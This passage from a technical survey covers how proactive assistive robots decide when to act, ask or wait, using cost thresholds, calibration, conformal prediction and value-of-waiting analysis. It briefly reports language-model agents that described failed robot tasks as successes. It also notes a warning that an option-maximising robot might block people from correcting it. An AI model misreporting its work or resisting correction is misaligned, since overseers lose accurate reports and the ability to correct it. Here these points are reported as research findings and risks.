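When there is a hazard, the robot can often act with little knowledge of the person's goal. For example, it can stop a pot from boiling over without knowing whether the person is making soup or pasta. The main risk is acting too late. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test of household robots, includes this time pressure by advancing time with each robot action while hazards develop on their own.

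Processing time alone can make a warning useless. When Yang and colleagues connected three commercial models to streaming video, the models averaged about 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, including network delays. The researchers' own two-model system, ProAgent, took about 1.1 seconds, partly because it processes earlier video before it needs to respond.

They also tested ProAgent on a small robot, Reachy Mini, with 20 cases in each of three categories. *Guidance* meant helping with an activity in progress, *warnings* meant responding to an emerging error or risk, and *interaction* meant noticing a person's need and engaging with them. The robot had general responsibilities but no list of events to respond to. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each system's response was from the right moment.

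| System | Guidance | Warnings | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 | 1.62 | 9.15 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 | 2.35 | 9.03 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.56 | 4.08 | 11.06 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 | 21.39 | 10.09 |

Four of the five systems were most accurate on warnings, perhaps because an emerging hazard is easier to see than a person's need for help or company. Gemini 3 was almost as accurate as ProAgent on warnings but much less accurate in the other two categories. These figures treat early and late responses as equally bad, which doesn't suit warnings. A warning one second before a pot boils over is more useful than one a second after, which is too late to prevent the spill.

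Yang and colleagues distinguish inferring a need from having permission to act on it, so a robot that recognises the danger might be allowed to call out about the pot but not to turn off the hob.

### Robots that act before the trigger

A robot that learns by imitating people may not wait for the intended trigger. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *HABIT* while collecting 164 hours of demonstrations in which one person remotely controlled a robot and another shared its workspace. In some tasks, the second person pointed at an object or container to show the robot what to do. In early recordings, they pointed immediately after the robot received its instruction, and a robot trained on these recordings began to act before the person pointed. Because the gesture had always come right after the instruction, the robot could learn to treat the instruction alone as its trigger.

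The researchers fixed this by varying the wait before the person pointed. In a task where the robot put bread in one of four containers, they recorded equal numbers of demonstrations with no wait and with waits of 1–5, 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 seconds. The instruction no longer predicted when the robot should move, but the gesture still did. The robot stopped moving too early and could wait up to four minutes for a gesture, although the longest wait in its training data was 30 seconds. This finding comes from observations during development rather than a controlled experiment.

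Song and colleagues also told the robot's operators to respond only to what was visible on camera. The operators knew the order of each task, so they could otherwise have moved the robot before their partner pointed. The recordings would have shown the robot's action without the cue that was supposed to trigger it.

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault with a different cause. Their robot plans movements in short sequences, called action chunks. In the training data, a chunk that began just before the person held out a hand could include the start of the handover. The robot therefore learned that movement sometimes follows a scene in which it should be waiting. During a long wait, it occasionally generated one of these chunks and offered a tool nobody had reached for. Adding more examples of waiting made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

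They solved this by generating several possible chunks and favouring those that kept the arm near a waiting position learned from the demonstrations. A second correction pulled the arm back towards that position if it began to drift. In a small comparison in which a person sat still for five minutes, the robot committed to a handover too early about seven times without these corrections and not at all with them. The corrections increased its average reaction time from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds when someone was ready for the object, but none of the 16 people in the main study indicated that this made the robot harder to work with.

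## Deciding how sure the robot must be

After a trigger, whether the robot should act depends on how likely the help is to be right, how much the person gains if it is, and how much they lose if it isn't. A simple formula combines all three into an action threshold, but engineers find it much harder to get reliable numbers to put into it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the help is right, $B$ the benefit of right help and $C$ the cost of wrong help, both compared with doing nothing. Acting has an expected value of $pB - (1-p)C$, which is above zero when

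$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

In the tea-or-coffee example, the right box is worth 10 and the wrong box is worth −8, so the threshold is 8/18, or 0.44. The robot starts with a belief of 0.6 in tea, which is above the threshold. Fetching the tea immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. The robot's belief of 0.4 in coffee falls just short. When a threshold is below one half, two incompatible actions can both pass it, and the robot should then choose the one with the higher expected value.

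The threshold depends on the ratio of $C$ to $B$ alone, so a designer doesn't need to measure either in absolute units, just to judge how many successes would make up for one failure. If one spilled kettle cancels out four well-poured cups, the robot should pour only when it is at least 80% sure.

Horvitz brought this reasoning to interface design in 1999 with *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting or check their calendar. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

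Horvitz assigned a utility, or value, to each of four outcomes. The user either has the goal ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$), and the software either acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$). Plotted against the probability of the goal, the expected utilities of acting and not acting are two straight lines. They cross at the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)] + [u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)]}$$

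The numerator is $C$, the harm done by acting when the user doesn't want it. The first bracket in the denominator is $B$, the benefit of acting when the user does want it. Writing out all four outcomes makes it easier to see how circumstances change the threshold. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold rises. If the user is in a hurry, going without help is worse, so the threshold falls. Horvitz also added a line for asking the user, which gives two thresholds, between which the software should ask.

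### Why one robot needs several thresholds

The table applies the formula to four actions. As before, the values are illustrative.

| Action | If right | If wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a box | 10 | −8 | 0.44 |
| Fetch a box, with an interruption that always costs 2 | 8 | −10 | 0.56 |
| Pour hot water, with a spill if it goes wrong | 10 | −40 | 0.80 |
| Steady someone who may be about to fall | 100 | −8 | 0.07 |

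An interruption makes correct help less valuable and wrong help worse, so even a small one noticeably raises the confidence the robot needs before acting. At a belief of 0.6, the robot should still fetch the tea despite the interruption, but it should not pour. It should steady someone even if the chance of a fall is only one in ten. A single threshold for every action would therefore make the robot pour when it should wait, fail to steady people who may fall, or both.

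A low threshold also means many false alarms. If the robot steadied people whenever the chance of a fall was just above 7%, more than nine in ten of these interventions would be unnecessary. That is worthwhile only if the harm from an unwanted hand on the arm is really as low as 8.

A robot can sometimes act with less certainty if it does less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. A kitchen robot that isn't sure enough to pour could fill the kettle, which is useful for either drink and easy to undo.

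The $p$ in the formula must also account for the chance that the robot carries out the action badly. Suppose the robot is 93% sure that the person wants tea and pours without spilling 85% of the time. If these chances are independent, its probability of success is 0.93 × 0.85 ≈ 0.79, just below the threshold for pouring. Some researchers estimate the chance of carrying out the action well separately. *VLAConf* (2026), for example, does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It scores how well successful demonstrations support what the robot is doing, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that score into a probability of success.

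### Whether the robot's confidence means anything

A robot is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives a probability of 0.8, it should be right 80% of the time. A robot that isn't calibrated can apply the formula correctly and still make bad decisions.

Suppose a robot reports 85% confidence in situations where it is right only 60% of the time. For fetching a box, it calculates an average gain of 7.3, but the actual average is 2.8, so the person is still better off. For pouring, it calculates an average gain of 2.5, but the actual result is an average loss of 10. Overconfidence does the most damage when mistakes are serious, because it lets the robot pass a high threshold meant to stop it. Underconfidence matters more for rare emergencies. A robot that puts the chance of a fall at 5% when it is really 15% will fail to act when it should.

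In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in three AI agents playing the video game Minecraft. When the researchers simply asked the agents how confident they were, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.27 for the agent using GPT-4V and 0.43 and 0.49 for the other two. Asking GPT-4V to reason step by step first reduced its gap to 0.16.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have also been overconfident. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared language-model agents' reports about a robot's tasks with the actual outcomes. Every model that failed at least once also reported some failures as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so the trials didn't test whether it would detect a failure. It also took 30 to 150 seconds to respond to each request, which is too slow for most of the help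 discussed here.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two options and a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The options keep the same ranking, so the model is right as often as before. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) calibrated a system that predicts a person's next action in everyday tasks, so that an assistive device acts only when the prediction is reliable. Calibration after training reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy about tenfold, with no loss of accuracy.

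However, a robot can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell a good prediction from a bad one. If someone drinks tea on 60% of mornings, a robot that predicts a 60% chance of tea every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores the person reaching for the coffee filters. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a related problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. When researchers changed parts of the model's reasoning, its stated confidence in what it saw barely changed in 64–73% of cases. After training designed to improve calibration, that share rose to 70–79%. A designer should therefore check whether confidence falls when the evidence gets worse, as well as whether it matches accuracy on average.

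Poor calibration can make a carefully derived threshold worse than an arbitrary one. *PRISM*, the paper on the software assistant mentioned earlier, compared three thresholds on a model before calibrating it. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score of 80.7%. A threshold calculated from the costs of false alarms and misses gave only 46.8%, because the assistant missed most of the moments when it should have helped. Adjusting that threshold to the estimated need for help raised the score to only 70.3%. After the model was trained to estimate need and acceptance, it scored 85.1%, and recalibrating its probabilities raised this to 86.6%, so most of the improvement came from better estimates.

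### Conformal prediction

Another approach lets a robot use unreliable confidence scores safely by measuring how unreliable they are. *Conformal prediction* produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 85%. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter:

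1. A language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The researchers set the cut-off using example scenarios whose right answers they already know. For each one, they subtract the model's confidence in the right answer from 1, so a high result means the model did badly. With $N$ examples and an allowed error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. For 400 examples and a 15% error rate, that is the 341st. If its value is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. With tea at 0.55 and coffee at 0.35, it would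 keep both and ask, but with tea at 0.93, it would fetch the tea.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model produces a lower cut-off and larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time while asking for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, KnowNo still reached 87% in a test without the physical robot, but asked for help 86% of the time.

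The 85% target isn't based on the consequences of an error, and it covers all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose the robot asks in 67 of 100 cases and acts alone in 33. All 15 permitted errors could fall among those 33, so the robot could meet the guarantee and still be wrong 45% of the time when it acts alone. In this worst case, letting it pour without help would be a very bad idea. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about people who use prediction sets to make decisions, because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to their goals.

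KnowNo also starts from a request, so to use it for proactive help, a designer would have to add "no help wanted" to the options and collect examples where that was the right answer. The guarantee also assumes that people answer questions accurately, that the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out its plan, and that new situations resemble the examples. The robot's own behaviour can make the last assumption false. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people change how they walk in response to a robot's route, so a guarantee based on their earlier movements may no longer hold. Its method recalculates the sets using simulated people who react to each new plan.

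Newer systems relax some of the other assumptions. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) predicts the results of several possible movements, describes them in words and has a vision-language model choose between them. The options include "none of the above", so the robot can detect that it lacks the skill for a task and ask a person to demonstrate.

The model's raw probabilities were so overconfident that conformal prediction had to produce very large prediction sets, so the robot asked too many questions. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model first list what the person might mean. If someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and every proposed movement goes to the right, the model might choose the right-hand side. When it lists the possible meanings first, it includes the possibility that the person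 may be left-handed.

In a test of moving a cup to one of two bins, an earlier system without calibration improved the robot's success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and letting the robot ask questions improved success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped the Minecraft agents, often led this model to treat nearly every instruction as ambiguous and ask a question. Each result came from only 20 trials, so the figures are uncertain, but they suggest that designers should test calibration methods on the robot's actual task.

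*CATWAY* (2026) combines calibrated confidence with costs to choose between three responses. Its benchmark includes 873 household items and tests the system on two types of robot absent from the calibration data. A single cut-off ignores how confidence changes during a task, so *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a model on the sequence of uncertainty scores. The model was better at recognising when a robot needed help than single-value thresholds, including conformal prediction.

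### Where the threshold rule falls short

Even with perfect probabilities, the right threshold varies between people because the costs and benefits do. For someone who can easily put the wrong box back, the mistake might cost 2, giving a threshold of 0.17. For someone who finds it hard to reach the counter, the mistake might cost 30, but the right box may also be worth more, perhaps 20, giving a threshold of 0.6. An average of the two thresholds would suit neither person, and a designer can't tell which way to move the threshold just from knowing that someone has a disability.

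One solution is to let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, as LookOut did. A waiting time is a simpler setting, and choosing a number of seconds is much easier than assigning a utility to unwanted help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 people solving sliding-block puzzles on a computer. In one condition, people pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose in advance how long they could be inactive before the software made some moves for them. They performed about equally well in both, but viewed the AI more positively when they had set the timer.

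Costs also change over time. *PRISM* acknowledges that its fixed costs are unrealistic, because a miss matters more near a deadline and a false alarm matters less when someone is visibly stuck. Annoyance can also build up. Suppose the first interruption of the morning costs nothing and each later one costs 2 more than the one before. The threshold for fetching a box then rises from 0.44 to 0.56, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.89. By the sixth interruption, the cost equals the full benefit of the right box, so the robot would gain nothing by acting even if it were certain.

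Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, handle this with a budget for interruptions over time. If a robot may interrupt only three times a day, using one interruption on a small favour could leave none for something more important. The value of that lost opportunity counts against every interruption, and so raises the threshold. They treat permission, however, as a fixed limit that no expected benefit can outweigh. A robot that isn't allowed to touch someone may not do so even if it assigns a value of 100 to preventing a fall.

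A robot also gets incomplete feedback about its threshold, because missed chances to help are harder to notice than mistaken help. Tang and colleagues warn that a system that learns only from accepted help will favour moments when help is easy to accept, and may overlook people who would have benefited at other times. A threshold that starts too high can stay that way, because the robot rarely acts in the situations that would reveal this.

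The formula's most serious weakness is that it compares acting now with never acting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a threshold on a calibrated risk is optimal for a single decision, under certain assumptions about losses. In a longer task, two situations can have the same risk of failure but call for different responses, because only one of the mistakes is easy to reverse. Doing nothing also has value, since the robot can keep watching and help later. In the kitchen example, fetching the tea at a belief of 0.6 has an expected value of 2.8, compared with zero for never helping. But the robot could also wait for the person's next step, and the threshold of 0.44 doesn't include the value of waiting.

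## Calculating what waiting is worth

If the robot in the kitchen example waits for the person's next step and fetches whichever box that step points to, it will be right 90% of the time, and the right box will still be worth 7:

$$0.9 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 8 = 5.5$$

Fetching the tea immediately is worth only 2.8, so waiting is worth nearly twice as much, even though the robot's belief was above the action threshold from the start. The difference of 2.7 is the *value of waiting*, which is the expected gain from deciding later with more evidence, minus the expected loss from the delay. If the right box kept its full value of 10, the extra evidence would raise the expected value from 2.8 to 8.2, a gain of 5.4. The delay lowers the value of the right box by 3, and the robot brings the right box 90% of the time, so the expected loss is 2.7.

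Waiting remains the better choice as long as late help is worth more than 4. At 4, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.8, the same as fetching the tea immediately. The choice also depends on how much the next step reveals. If each step matched the person's drink only 75% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.25, and below 72% the robot should fetch the tea immediately.

Waiting for a second step is a mistake in this example. The robot's accuracy would rise only from 90% to 92%, while the value of the right box would fall from 7 to 4. The expected value would be about 3.2, even if the robot did nothing when the two steps conflicted.

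### Comparing now with the best later decision

The general rule is to compare acting now with making the best possible decision after the next observation. That later decision may be to act, to wait again or to leave the person alone:

$$V_t(b) = \max\{A_t(b),\ \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b')]\}$$

$V_t(b)$ is the value of deciding well from step $t$ onwards with belief $b$. $A_t(b)$ is the expected value of the best help the robot can give now, and $b'$ is its belief after the next observation. The calculation works backwards from the last moment at which help is useful, when the only alternative to acting is doing nothing. This method is called *dynamic programming*.

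In the kitchen, it gives a different threshold at each step:

| When | Value of the right box | Threshold if the alternative is never helping | Threshold if the robot can also wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| One step later | 7 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Two steps later | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The robot's initial belief of 0.6 in tea is below the threshold of 0.75, so it should wait. After one step, its belief is either 0.93 in tea or 0.86 in coffee. Both are above the new threshold of 0.72, so it should act. The threshold that allows for waiting falls over time because the robot has fewer chances left to learn, while the simple threshold rises because late help is worth less. The two thresholds meet at the last step, where waiting has no value.

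Evidence is worth waiting for even though the robot doesn't expect to become any surer of tea on average. Its belief in tea will rise to 0.93 with probability 0.58 or fall to 0.14 with probability 0.42, which averages to its current 0.6. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which is about language-model agents that can pay to hand over a task, compares this to a stock option. An option can be valuable even if the expected share price never changes, because its owner can decide whether to use it after seeing the price. Similarly, the robot benefits from waiting because it can switch to coffee if its belief in tea falls.

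Evidence that wouldn't change the robot's decision has no such value. If the robot were 98% sure the person wanted tea, seeing them reach for the coffee filters would lower its confidence only to 84%, and it would fetch the tea anyway. Waiting would then lose about 2.9 and gain nothing. Tang and colleagues make the same point about clarifying questions, whose value as information depends on whether the answer changes what the assistant does next.

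*Anticipatory Robot Goalkeeping via Monotone Optimal Stopping* (2026) applies the rule to a task with much less time. Before a kick, a robot goalkeeper has the most time to move but the least evidence about where the ball will go. The system learns the difference in value between moving now and waiting one more interval, and moves when the difference favours acting. The researchers also constrain it so that, other things being equal, greater urgency never makes waiting more attractive. The goalkeeper can change direction, for example if the kicker feints, which makes an early move less risky. Easy correction has a similar effect in the kitchen. If the penalty for the wrong box were 2 instead of 8, acting immediately would be worth 5.2 and waiting 6.1, so the robot would lose much less by acting immediately.

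A robot can also use the time to get a better view. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses a choice between two rewards when the value of one is uncertain and the decision-maker has to move to claim either. Delay is often optimal if the rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small. If observations improve at closer range, approaching the uncertain reward to learn more about it can be optimal even when it looks slightly worse.

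### Timing deliveries to a person's work

In the kitchen, the robot chooses between a few discrete moments, but on an assembly task it may have to predict to the second when someone will need a part. *Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration* (Hawkins, Vo and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that predicts when a person will reach each stage and chooses the robot's actions to minimise the expected cost of keeping them waiting. *Anticipating Human Actions for Collaboration* (Hawkins, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to tasks that people can complete in several ways.

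Hawkins, Bansal and colleagues, in *Modeling structured activity to support human-robot collaboration*, describe how the extended system delivers bins of parts:

1. It learns from training data how long each action usually takes and how much that time varies.
2. It tracks the person's hands and estimates which bin they are reaching into.
3. It combines this evidence with the rules of the task to estimate when each action started or will start, including the possibility that it never happens because the person is building something else. For example, nobody can take a part from a bin that hasn't arrived.
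4. It chooses when to deliver and remove each bin, giving more weight to the versions of the task that the person is more likely to be following.

The planner minimises the expected sum of squared waiting times:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i^2\Big]$$

where $w_i$ is how long the person waits for bin $i$. Squaring makes long waits much more costly than short ones. A single ten-second wait costs 100, while ten waits of one second cost 10 in total.

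This formula penalises only late arrival. If a bin arrives early, $w_i$ is zero however long the bin stands unused. Early delivery can still cause delays indirectly, because the workspace holds only three bins. A bin that arrives too soon can take the place of one the person needs sooner, and the robot then has to spend time removing it. The planner therefore suits a workbench better than a kitchen, where an unwanted box can be a nuisance even if there is plenty of room.

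*Optimization of the Waiting Time for H-R Coordination* (2017) counts both kinds of mistiming. In a handover, the person waits if the robot is late and the robot stands idle if it is early, and the analysis assigns a separate cost to each. If both costs grow in proportion to time, the best arrival time satisfies

$$P(\text{the person is ready first}) = \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_h}$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of a second of the robot's time and $c_h$ the cost of a second of the person's. If the person's time matters nine times as much, the robot should arrive early enough that there is only a 10% chance of finding them already waiting. The formula has the same form as the action threshold, but it deals only with when to arrive. A robot that may be bringing the wrong object needs to account for that cost as well.

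Hawkins and colleagues tested a robot under uncertainty about both timing and the goal. A person built one of two wooden toys without telling the robot which. Both toys had the same base, whose six parts were in a bin already on the table, and each toy then needed three more bins of its own. While the person built the base, the robot couldn't tell which toy they were making, but it had time to deliver the next bin for each. The person's first reach into one of those bins was evidence of which toy they were making. The robot could then bring the two remaining bins for that toy, or hedge by continuing to supply both toys.

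In simulation, the best choice depended on how reliable the hand tracking was and whether the robot's model reflected that. When the tracking was accurate and the robot had high confidence in it, the robot committed to a toy after the first reach and the person hardly waited. When the tracking was inaccurate but the robot was just as confident, it occasionally committed to the wrong toy, so the next two bins were useless. When the robot had low confidence in the tracking, it tended to deliver bins for both toys, which was slower if the tracking was accurate.

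The researchers also ran three trials of each combination with a real robot arm:

| Hand tracking | Robot's confidence in it | Total waiting time in each trial (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | High | 5.0, 7.9, 20.4 |
| Accurate | Low | 8.0, 18.1, 25.0 |
| Inaccurate | High | 12.2, 13.6, 21.0 |
| Inaccurate | Low | 16.5, 19.6, 27.3 |

High confidence reduced waiting here even when the tracking was inaccurate, contrary to what the simulation might suggest. These results don't show that overconfidence is harmless, though, because the researchers shifted the tracking by only 6 centimetres, and three trials may be too few to reveal a rare but serious commitment to the wrong toy.

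### When delay costs nothing

While the person was building the shared base, the robot lost nothing by not knowing which toy they had chosen. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, analyse this situation for shared control with a joystick. Their example is a robot on a flat surface that has to reach one of two goals, both to its right, one higher and one lower. They consider three positions along the way:

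| Position | Best motion | Person's command | Effect of not knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right, for both goals | Right | None |
| B | Diagonally towards the goal | Right | The robot can't start moving up or down |
| C | Up or down, depending on the goal | Up or down | None, because the command reveals the goal |

Predicting the goal earlier helps only at B, where the best motion already depends on the goal but the person's command doesn't yet show which goal it is. At A, the robot doesn't need to know the goal. At C, it does, but the person's command already shows it.

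The kitchen has equivalents of all three. If the next job is to fill the kettle, the robot can help without knowing which drink the person wants. If the person is reaching for the teapot, the robot can see what to fetch. If the person is setting down a mug, the situation is like position B. The robot could already be fetching the right box, but it can't tell which one that is, because both tea and coffee drinkers set down mugs. This is the only one of the three situations in which waiting for more evidence delays useful help.

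Aronson and Admoni prove that, under certain assumptions, the person's own commands will usually reveal the goal when the robot most needs to know it. They measure the robot's *regret*, which is the value it loses by not taking the best action. Let $R_{\min}$ be the regret of the second-best action, $R_{\max}$ the regret of the worst, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. Once $R_{\min}$ is large enough,

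$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1 + e^{R_{\min}}/(|A|-1)}$$

The proof first shows that, when the best action is sufficiently better than the alternatives, a robot that sees the person give the best command will respond with the best motion. The robot can therefore go wrong only when the person gives some other command. The proof then uses the noisily rational model described earlier, in which the probability of choosing a worse action falls exponentially with how much worse it is. As the stakes rise, each mistake does more harm, but the probability of a mistake falls faster than the harm grows.

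Suppose there are five possible actions and the worst has twice the regret of the second-best. When $R_{\min}$ is 2, 4 and 6, the upper limit on expected regret is about 1.4, 0.55 and 0.12. This upper limit approaches zero as $R_{\min}$ grows, provided $R_{\max}$ doesn't grow exponentially with it.

The result covers a single decision between two goals already on the robot's list, with a finite set of actions. The robot must also have the correct value of each action for each goal. The most questionable assumption is that people become more accurate as mistakes become more serious. That may be true of someone carefully choosing a direction, but a person with a tremor won't necessarily steer a cup of coffee more accurately because a spill would burn them.

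### How a restricted joystick hides the goal

The result can fail to hold even if the person does everything right. Many robot arms can move and turn in six independent ways at once, but a standard joystick controls only two at a time, so the person has to switch between modes, for example from moving the robot's hand left and right to tilting it. Under this arrangement, called *modal control*, the person may have no way to command the best overall motion.

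At position B, a person with an unrestricted joystick would probably push diagonally, which would reveal the goal. If the joystick allows only horizontal or vertical commands, pushing right may be the best command for either goal, so the robot can't infer the goal from that command. The interface causes this ambiguity, not a mistake by the person. This matters particularly for assistive robots because the people who most need help controlling a robot arm may also have the most restricted controls.

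Aronson and Admoni tested whether gaze could show what a person wanted before their joystick commands did. Twelve people at home used a joystick and a live video feed to control a robot arm in a laboratory and pick up one of two cups. They usually began by moving the arm forward and tilting its hand to face the cups, which was necessary for either cup. The robot could have moved sideways and turned its hand towards the correct handle at the same time, but the joystick commands didn't yet show which cup the person wanted.

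Each participant completed four trials with predictions from the joystick, four with predictions from gaze, and four with both. In 21 of the 47 combined trials that the researchers analysed, gaze produced a prediction within the first 20 seconds, before most people had begun cup-specific movements. These trials were shorter than those using the joystick alone and required less joystick input. The robot began helping with sideways movement earlier, while its help with forward movement was the same, as expected from the three-position analysis. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the researchers grouped these trials by where people happened to look, and someone who looks at a cup early may also have chosen it more decisively.

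Adding gaze brought no overall improvement across the combined trials. It produced a late prediction in nine trials and none in the other 17. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze only for an initial prediction and dropping it once the joystick commands reveal the goal.

Gaze alone was worse than the joystick. In about a third of the trials that used gaze, people never looked directly at either cup long enough to register. An early wrong prediction was more harmful than no prediction because it tended to reinforce itself. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the robot moved towards it. The person then looked at that cup to avoid hitting it, which raised the robot's estimate that they wanted it. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot had predicted.

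### When the person reveals the goal later

In position A, the robot can make progress while it waits. More often, each action is better for some goals than for others, so the robot has to weigh immediate progress against its ability to help later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse this trade-off in a *delayed specification assistance game*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns nothing more until the person reveals the true goal at a random time $t$. It then pursues that goal as well as it can.

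The question is what the robot should do before time $t$. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy maximises the sum of two terms, which, apart from a constant factor, are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar{R}(s_i)\ +\ \gamma^t\, \bar{V}^*(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the world at step $i$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\bar{R}(s)$ is the reward of being in state $s$, averaged over the possible goals. $\bar{V}^*(s)$ is how much the robot could achieve from that state if it knew the goal, also averaged over those goals. The first term therefore measures the expected reward before the person reveals their goal, and the second measures how well placed the robot is to serve that goal, whatever it is.

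In their examples, a driver between fares can wait near many likely customers, and an empty restaurant can prepare ingredients for a range of orders. Similarly, a kitchen robot could heat water for tea or coffee instead of brewing tea that a coffee drinker won't want.

The balance between the two terms depends on how soon the person is likely to reveal the goal. If the person has a fixed probability $p$ of doing so at each step, the robot can find the best policy by treating each state as though its reward were

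$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}^*(s)$$

and discounting future rewards by $(1-p)\gamma$. A higher $p$ puts more weight on keeping options open. If the revelation is likely to be very far off, the robot can do no better than pursue the highest average reward. This version is also much easier to compute, because the robot can use ordinary planning methods without tracking how its belief might change.

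The same reasoning applies to the tea box. Suppose the robot learns nothing from the person's movements, but the person has a fixed chance of naming the drink at each of the next two steps. Waiting is better than fetching the tea immediately if that chance is above about 28%. If the person were certain to name the drink at the next step, waiting would be worth 7, compared with 5.5 when the robot has to rely on a step that is right only 90% of the time.

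Turner and colleagues tested whether keeping options open helps in two small simulated worlds. They compared an agent that pursued only its stated objective with one that was also penalized for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. After ten steps, they measured how well each agent could pursue objectives it hadn't seen. In a world where careless movement could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalized agent did better on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In the other world, where the agent could bump into a moving person, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers are unsure why. A general preference for keeping options open therefore doesn't always help, especially when the designer can't say which future goals are likely.

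Turner and colleagues also note that maximising options can be a bad idea when a robot shares its surroundings with people. The robot might prevent people from correcting it to preserve its ability to act, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

The theorem excludes that possibility by assuming that the robot's actions don't affect when the person reveals the goal. A robot in this model can brew tea too soon and waste the leaves, but the person will still eventually say that they wanted coffee. In a real kitchen, someone who finds a pot of tea waiting may drink it and never reach for the coffee filters. The theorem therefore accounts for the options a robot can lose by acting early, but not for the evidence it can lose about what the person wanted.

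## How early action destroys evidence of the person's goal

When a robot brings tea early, it changes what the person does next, and so what it can learn from them. The argument that this is a problem has four steps:

1. The robot can't observe the person's goal, so it infers the goal from what they do.
2. An action is evidence only if people with different goals would act differently. Reaching for the teapot is informative because someone who wants tea is nine times as likely to do it as someone who wants coffee. Filling the kettle isn't informative, because both would do it.
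3. Early help changes the person's behaviour. The robot may take the informative step itself, or its help may make people with different goals behave more alike.
4. The robot then has less evidence about whether its help was right, so it may never learn that it was wrong.

This reduction in evidence is *evidence loss*. The third step is the one most open to dispute, because wrong help sometimes provokes a clear objection that reveals the goal. One way to measure the net effect is

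$$L = I(G;U) - I(G;U')$$

where $G$ is the goal, $U$ is what the person does unaided, and $U'$ is what they do after the robot has acted. $I$ is *mutual information*, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the kitchen example, the robot starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the drink, and the person's next unaided step removes 0.51 of them.

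### The robot takes the revealing step itself

The simplest way to lose evidence is to do the person's next step for them. If the robot brews the tea, the person has no reason to reach for the teapot or the coffee filters, and the robot never sees which they would have chosen.

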